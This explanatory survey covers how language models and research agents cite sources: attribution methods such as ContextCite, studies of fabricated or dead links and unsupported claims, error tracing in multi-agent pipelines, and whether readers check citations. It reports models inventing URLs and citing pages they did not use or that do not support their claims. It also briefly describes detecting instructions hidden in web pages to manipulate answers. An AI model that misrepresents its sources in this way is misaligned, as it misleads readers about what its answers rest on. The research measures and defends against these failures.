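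2. It converts each probability p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value and so suit a linear model better.
3. It fits the equation log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was kept and 0 if not.
4. The weight wᵢ is the score of sentence i.

Suppose a model has written "The album came out in November 1968" from a context of three sentences:

1. *Wonderwall Music* came out in November 1968.
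2. *Wonderwall Music* was George Harrison's first solo album.
3. The Beatles released a double album in 1968.

These are invented probabilities of that statement after five random removals:

| Sentences kept | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.88 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.12 | −2 |
| 1 only | 0.73 | 1 |
| 3 only | 0.05 | −3 |

The equation that fits all five rows is log-odds = −3 + 4v₁ + 1v₂ + 0v₃. Sentence 1 has a score of 4, so including it multiplies the odds of the statement by about 55. Sentence 2 raises the odds slightly, and sentence 3 has no effect. If the model had learned the date in training, the probability might have stayed near 0.9 whichever sentences the program removed. All three scores would then be close to zero, and a citation to sentence 1 would be correct but unfaithful.

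Real contexts are longer. The Natural Questions articles in the study averaged 103 sentences, so removing them one at a time would take about 103 runs of the model. Random removal needs far fewer runs because most statements depend on only a few sentences, and the fitting method (LASSO) pushes the weights of the others to zero. In tests on two small models, ContextCite with 32 removals did at least as well as scores based on attention weights, gradients or similarity of meaning.

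But a low score is hard to interpret. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear equation to fail when many sentences contain the same information. If any one of five sentences is enough to produce the date, a plain linear fit gives each a sixteenth of the score it would get alone. Scores this low can look much like those for an answer from memory, and search results often repeat each other. The method can also miss indirect reliance. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age follows from the first sentence of the answer, so removing the birth date from the context may barely affect how likely the model is to give that age.

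Using 32 removals takes about 32 times as much compute as writing the answer, although the runs can happen at the same time and serve every statement in it. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) reduced this compute by using removals once for each model to learn which of its attention heads best predict their effect. Scoring a new answer then takes no removals, and the scores are about as good. *Tokengeist* (2026) also found attention more useful for tracing sources through agents' conversations. On one benchmark, attention-based methods reached the original source in 89.5 to 94.1 percent of cases. ContextCite reached it in 83.2 to 84.5 percent and needed 64 times as many passes through the model.

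None of these shortcuts guarantees accurate scores. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of removing each token by itself can be estimated to within an error of ε, using a number of model runs that grows in proportion to √log(1/ε) / ε and doesn't depend on the length of the context. The proof assumes that the model's output changes smoothly as tokens are given less weight. Experiments on a model with 1 billion parameters were consistent with that assumption.

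### Teaching a model to name what it learned from

ContextCite can't trace an answer that the model gives from memory, because there is nothing in the context to remove. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model name the training document that such an answer came from. They wrote 100,000 short documents about invented people and gave each document an identifier. One document includes the sentence "Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams" and has the identifier bro-goo-aus-joh, made from the surnames in the document.

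The researchers trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on these documents with the identifiers inserted. They then trained it to answer questions and name the source, using only half of the documents, and tested it on the other half. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8 percent of the questions correctly, and its first choice of document was right for 47.3 percent of those correct answers. Placing the identifier only at the end of each document failed unless the model also recited the rest of the document before giving the identifier. Repeating the identifier lengthened the training text by about 80 percent and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose.

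Each fact appeared in only one document, apart from reshuffled copies under the same identifier, so a correct citation was also a faithful one, meaning it named the document the model had learned the fact from. On the web, hundreds of pages may state the same fact, and a model could cite one that supports its answer but that it didn't learn the fact from.

The method also did badly on real documents. When Huang and colleagues repeated the identifier after each fact in scientific papers, citation precision was 2.5 percent, hardly better than when the identifier appeared only at the end. Their own method of citing from memory, which adds practice questions, also worked on fictional documents written after the model's original training, where its precision was 24.4 percent. That result is better evidence of faithfulness, because the model couldn't have learned those facts earlier.

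### When faithfulness matters

Someone trying to find the cause of an error needs to know what the model used. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, a search for supporting sources may find nothing, because no source supports the mistake. ContextCite can identify the sentence the model misread. It can also expose text hidden in a web page to manipulate the answer. In small tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, ContextCite gave the planted instruction the highest score more than 95 percent of the time. The exceptions included instructions that changed the answer only slightly.

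Faithfulness also matters to people who are responsible for a system's answers over time. Suppose a hospital gives a model its current drug guidelines, and the model answers from memory but cites them. Every citation will pass an audit of support as long as the guidelines agree with what the model learned. When the hospital later changes a dose, the model may repeat the old one and cite the new page, as the models in *Cited but Unused* did with altered values. For models that reason before answering, the attention method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues can also help a reviewer see which steps in the written reasoning affected the conclusion.

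A reader who wants to check one fact needs only a source that supports it. If the cited page states that Berlin is the capital of Germany and the page is reliable, it doesn't matter whether the model read it before or after choosing its answer. People also cite books for things they already knew. Van Dort and Heuss worry that unfaithful citations make answers seem more credible than they are, especially in technical fields where readers can't judge the source themselves. Developers therefore have good reason to measure faithfulness, but a faithful citation wouldn't protect those readers from a model that had relied on a bad source.

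## How reliable are the citations of current research agents, and do readers check them?

OpenAI, Google and Perplexity now offer research agents that write long reports with many citations, shown as links beside the claims. If a user asks for a comparison of two medical treatments, for example, the agent searches the web many times and opens the pages that look useful before it writes the report.

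These citations can fail in three ways. Suppose a report gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres and adds a link. The link may be dead, because the model made up the address or the page has gone offline. The page may be about a moon festival. Or it may describe the moon at length but give no diameter, or a different one. Readers who click will notice a dead link and can see at a glance that a page is about a festival, but they have to read the page to find the last kind of failure.

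### Addresses that lead nowhere

Language models made up references before they could browse. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) lists several incidents, including that of a New York lawyer sanctioned in 2023 for submitting a brief with court cases that ChatGPT had invented. In *CiteME*, Press, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2024) gave models excerpts from machine learning papers with one reference removed. Without a search tool, no model named the missing paper for more than 18.5 percent of the excerpts. GPT-4o with a search engine reached 35.3 percent, and human experts with two minutes per excerpt reached 69.7 percent.

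Rao and colleagues measured how often newer systems cite pages that don't exist. They took about 23,000 addresses that ten models and agents had given in response to DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks. A program tried to load each page. If it failed, it looked for the page in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. A dead link with an archived copy counted as stale, and one without a copy counted as fabricated. These are the results for five of the ten systems:

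| System | Addresses | Dead links (%) | Fabricated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5 | 13.3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5 | 3.2 |

Each of the ten systems fabricated between 3 and 13 percent of the addresses it cited. The two research agents together fabricated 10.7 percent, and the eight models with ordinary search fabricated 4.8 percent. Rao and colleagues suggest that errors may build up over repeated rounds of searching and summarizing, but the difference seems to come from Google's agent alone. It supplied almost three quarters of the agents' addresses, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight search models.

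The archive test also wrongly counts a real page as fabricated if the page vanished before the Wayback Machine saved it. This raises the fabrication rates, although Rao and colleagues describe them as lower bounds. The figures for dead links don't depend on the archive.

Three newer models answered questions from ExpertQA, a set written by experts in 32 fields. Of the 168,021 web addresses they cited, 8.2 percent were dead. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 4.0 percent in mathematics and 17.4 percent in health care and medicine.

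Dead links are fairly easy to prevent. Rao and colleagues wrote a short program that tests whether a web address works, and let the models use it to correct their own citations. On 435 ExpertQA questions, confirmed dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The program couldn't classify another 10 to 20 percent of addresses, often because the site blocked it. In a sample of these, 89 percent were live or blocked. If the other 11 percent were dead, GPT-5.1 and Claude would still have had about 3 percent dead links. The much smaller GPT-5 nano used the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had flagged.

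### Working links that don't support the claim

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with citations. A program split each report into sentences, matched them with their citations, and tried to load each cited page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts, numbers and dates. A sentence failed the support test if the page contradicted it, didn't contain the information, or left the judge uncertain.

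| Model | Link works (%) | Page on topic (%) | Claim supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| OSS-120B (open model) | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

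For all 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94 percent of links worked and more than 80 percent of pages were relevant, but the cited pages supported only 39 to 77 percent of claims. A reader who only glances at the linked page would therefore usually be satisfied, even when it doesn't support the claim. Newer models weren't always better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2. The study appeared in May 2026, so it doesn't cover the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

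Onweller and colleagues drew on a pool of 130 questions, but each model seems to have answered only 30, because the share of questions on which it produced a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth. GPT-5 Mini still produced 1,272 claims, but claims from the same report often share sources and mistakes, so small differences between models mean little.

In a second experiment, they limited how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make. These are the shares of supported claims:

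| Limit on tool calls | GPT-5.4 (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

The average drop from 2 to 150 calls was 42 percentage points, while links and relevance stayed above 92 percent. Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload, because a model that has read many pages is more likely to mix up their facts. An agent with many pages may also keep less of each one. Chaganti found that a small model's share of supported claims rose from 0.45 to 0.58 when it saw the first 1,500 characters of each retrieved source instead of the first 400.

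The direction of the effect is believable, but its size is uncertain. Onweller and colleagues don't report how many claims each figure is based on, and the 78.6 percent could come from as few as 14 claims (11 of 14). The results of the two experiments are also hard to reconcile. In the main experiment, the models from the three large companies made 73 to 211 tool calls, and GPT-5.4 scored 47.7 percent. If those counts are per report, the results of the second experiment would imply a score below 40 percent.

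### Did the judge read the whole page?

For the relevance test, Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. They don't mention cutting pages for the support test, but their pseudocode passes the same page text to both tests. The judge in the support test may therefore have seen only part of each page.

Cutting pages short would hardly affect the relevance scores, because the opening of a page usually makes its topic clear. But it could make correct citations fail the support test, as ALCE's short passages can. If 80 of 100 claims had real support, but the supporting passage for a quarter of those 80 came after the cut, the score would be 60 percent instead of 80.

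This could produce the reported pattern of high relevance and low support. It could also exaggerate the effect of more searching, if agents that search longer cite longer documents. It would not easily explain why Claude Opus 4.5 scored 29 points higher than GPT-5.4, unless the two models cite very different kinds of page. Rescoring the same claims with the full pages would settle the question.

### Why DeepResearch Bench gives higher scores

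*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reported much better citations a year earlier. The cited page supported the statement 78 percent of the time for OpenAI's research agent, 81 percent for Google's, 84 percent for Grok's and 90 percent for Perplexity's. Two Claude models with ordinary search reached 94 percent, but two of Perplexity's search models scored only 39 and 49 percent.

| | Du and colleagues | Onweller and colleagues |
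|---|---|---|
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash | a language model calibrated on 50 to 100 manually reviewed judgements |
| Unit | a distinct statement with its address | a sentence with its citation |
| Tasks | 100 research tasks written by experts | questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp |
| Systems | commercial agents and search models of early 2025 | 14 models, up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 |

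Part of the gap probably comes from how each study counts claims. When several sentences come before one citation, Onweller and colleagues' program assigns the citation to all of them. If a paragraph has four sentences and a link at the end that supports only the last, their method counts one supported claim out of four. Du and colleagues use a language model to extract statements and the URLs cited for them. It may pair the link with the last sentence alone, which gives one out of one. They also merge statements that repeat the same fact from the same page.

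The first method is harsh on a writer who meant the link to cover one sentence, but many readers will assume the link covers the whole paragraph.

The judges may also differ in strictness. Du and colleagues have their judge decide, yes or no, whether the page gives sufficient evidence. They compared their scores for report quality with human ratings, but not their citation scores. Automatic judges make many mistakes on single claims, so using a different judge could easily change a score by several points.

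The tasks also differ. BrowseComp consists of very hard questions with short answers, and an agent that can't find the answer may cite pages that only partly support the one it gives. Neither group scored the other's reports, so it is unknown how much of the gap is due to each of these causes.

A pass-or-fail score also doesn't show how serious the failures are. Like AttrScore, the judge in *CompareDR* (2026) separates contradiction from missing evidence. It also has a label for partial support, and is instructed not to count a page that couldn't be loaded as a contradiction.

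Even agents with higher scores produce many unsupported citations in a long report. Google's agent averaged 111 supported citations per task at 81 percent accuracy, which implies roughly 25 unsupported ones per report.

### Which agent in a team makes the mistake?

Many research agents divide the work among several agents. A searcher summarizes or quotes web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report. Each handover can lose a citation or change a fact. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three leading open-source systems on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench.

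The researchers tested each agent against its own input rather than the original web pages. An agent makes a mistake if it writes something its input doesn't support, relies on input that had no citation, drops the citation, or keeps only some of the citations it needs. A program traces an unsupported sentence by starting with the agent that wrote the final report. If that agent made no mistake, the program moves back to the agent that supplied the information. On 50 sentences, the method gave the same label as human annotators 76 percent of the time.

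| System | Sentences with full support (%) | Errors traced to the orchestrator (%) | Errors that are invented content (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7 | 84.7 | 31 |
| MS-Agent | 28.5 | 52.6 | 11 |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1 | 100.0 | 95 |

The first column covers only sentences that need a citation, and those without one count as failures. Most errors in AI-Q and MS-Agent involved lost or incomplete citations, so the information itself may have been sound. MS-Agent, for example, sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the web pages they were based on. TrajectoryKit, which uses a much smaller model throughout, often attached an invented statistic to a real source.

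The orchestrator's large share of the errors is partly due to how they were traced. The method works backwards from the report and stops at the first mistake, so if the researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. Tested separately, AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in 70.8 percent of its sentences, and its orchestrator in 30.9 percent. Agents that worked on one document at a time were far more reliable. AI-Q's searcher made mistakes in 3.8 percent of the snippets it copied out, but in 62.0 percent of its summaries of several pages.

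Hirsch and colleagues then tried two fixes on AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator the original snippets instead of the researcher's notes, and the other told it to use only information with citations. On a larger set of 50 tasks, each fix raised the share of supported sentences by about 5 points from 64.5 percent. With standard errors of 3 to 4 points, those gains could be due to chance. Giving the orchestrator the snippets still makes sense because it removes the least reliable step.

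### Audits of AI search and chatbots

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and concluded that they are "all bad at citing news". The British fact-checking organization Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims that were circulating online. Several repeated the misinformation, even after Full Fact had published articles about it. These questions are deliberately difficult, so the results don't give an error rate for ordinary use.

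Some bad citations would pass every test described above. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) concerns pages that exist and may well support the sentences beside them, but a propaganda outlet is a poor source. According to Jordaan's *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (2026), audits by three teams also found that chatbots can get the facts right but fail on context and judgement.

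Invented material also gets into professional documents. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI*, describes a report by the consulting firm that was full of AI hallucinations. Hale also cites a warning from the company GPTZero that invented citations are becoming more common.

Asta, a research assistant for scientific literature, did better. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) found only a few broken links in Asta's reports of 1,500 to 4,000 words. When Asta has no relevant passage for a claim, it labels the claim "LLM memory", much as Gao and colleagues recommended for RARR. Claims with this label had almost disappeared by the study's second round of tests.

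### How often do readers open citations?

Most readers rarely check citations, although attribution is supposed to let them verify claims. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Participants could see a source's address by moving the mouse over its number, and they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8 percent). About 42 percent of those who saw citations checked at least one during the experiment. These figures overstate how often participants read the sources, since seeing an address counted as a check.

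People don't check much more when their task is to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine AI assistants. The students interacted most with ChatGPT's references, but hovered over only about 22 percent of them and clicked about 12 percent. Satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5, even for assistants with less accurate references. Twelve students are too few for a precise estimate, but the results agree with those of the larger experiment. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) cites a survey in which only one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links.

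Many professionals don't check either, though they have stronger reasons to. *GhostCite* (2026) surveyed researchers and found that 23 of 30 peer reviewers don't check references thoroughly, and that 13 of 75 researchers who use AI cite papers it suggests without reading them. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who had briefly tried an AI system for literature reviews rated their trust in its unchecked summaries at 4 or 5 out of 5.

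### Do citations raise trust even when they are wrong?

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, some participants saw citations found by searching the web for the answer they were reading, and others saw irrelevant citations left over from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but they trusted answers with irrelevant citations less than answers with valid ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

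A larger study, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), found no such difference. Li and Aral showed answers from Google's AI Overviews to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Adding reference links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. The increase was the same for valid links as for broken or invented ones. The links clearly raised trust on three of the nine questions, including one about jobs and AI, but not on vaccines or gun control.

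The two studies may disagree because bad citations were easier to notice in the first. Hovering over a citation number there could reveal a web address about an unrelated subject, while a link in the second study could look right until someone clicked it. Addresses fabricated by research agents are more like the links in the second study, since they usually look plausible.

Citations can also make correct statements more convincing, which helps when people would otherwise doubt them. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) found this for a chatbot that analyses data and links its claims to the steps of the analysis. But readers who don't check citations trust bad ones about as much as good ones.

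### Do citations help readers notice errors?

People who checked citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment trusted the answers less. People who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check it, so this doesn't prove that checking exposed errors. When participants looked at a random citation, they rated their trust in the answer at 7.55 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could be due to chance. A random citation therefore no longer raised trust once someone looked at it, but it didn't make people distrust the answer either. That is partly reasonable, because a true answer can have an irrelevant citation.

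Making the evidence easier to see may not be enough to change readers' behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches each claim in an answer about scientific papers with its evidence. The 26 participants trusted the language model less than when they used an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. Some had little time to edit the answers, and a study this small could have missed a moderate effect.

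Readers can expose a very unreliable report by carefully checking a few citations, but they will miss most of the errors in a fairly good one. Suppose a report has 40 citations and half of them don't support their claims. A reader who picks four at random and reads the cited pages carefully has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad citation. If only four of the 40 are bad, the chance falls to 36 percent.
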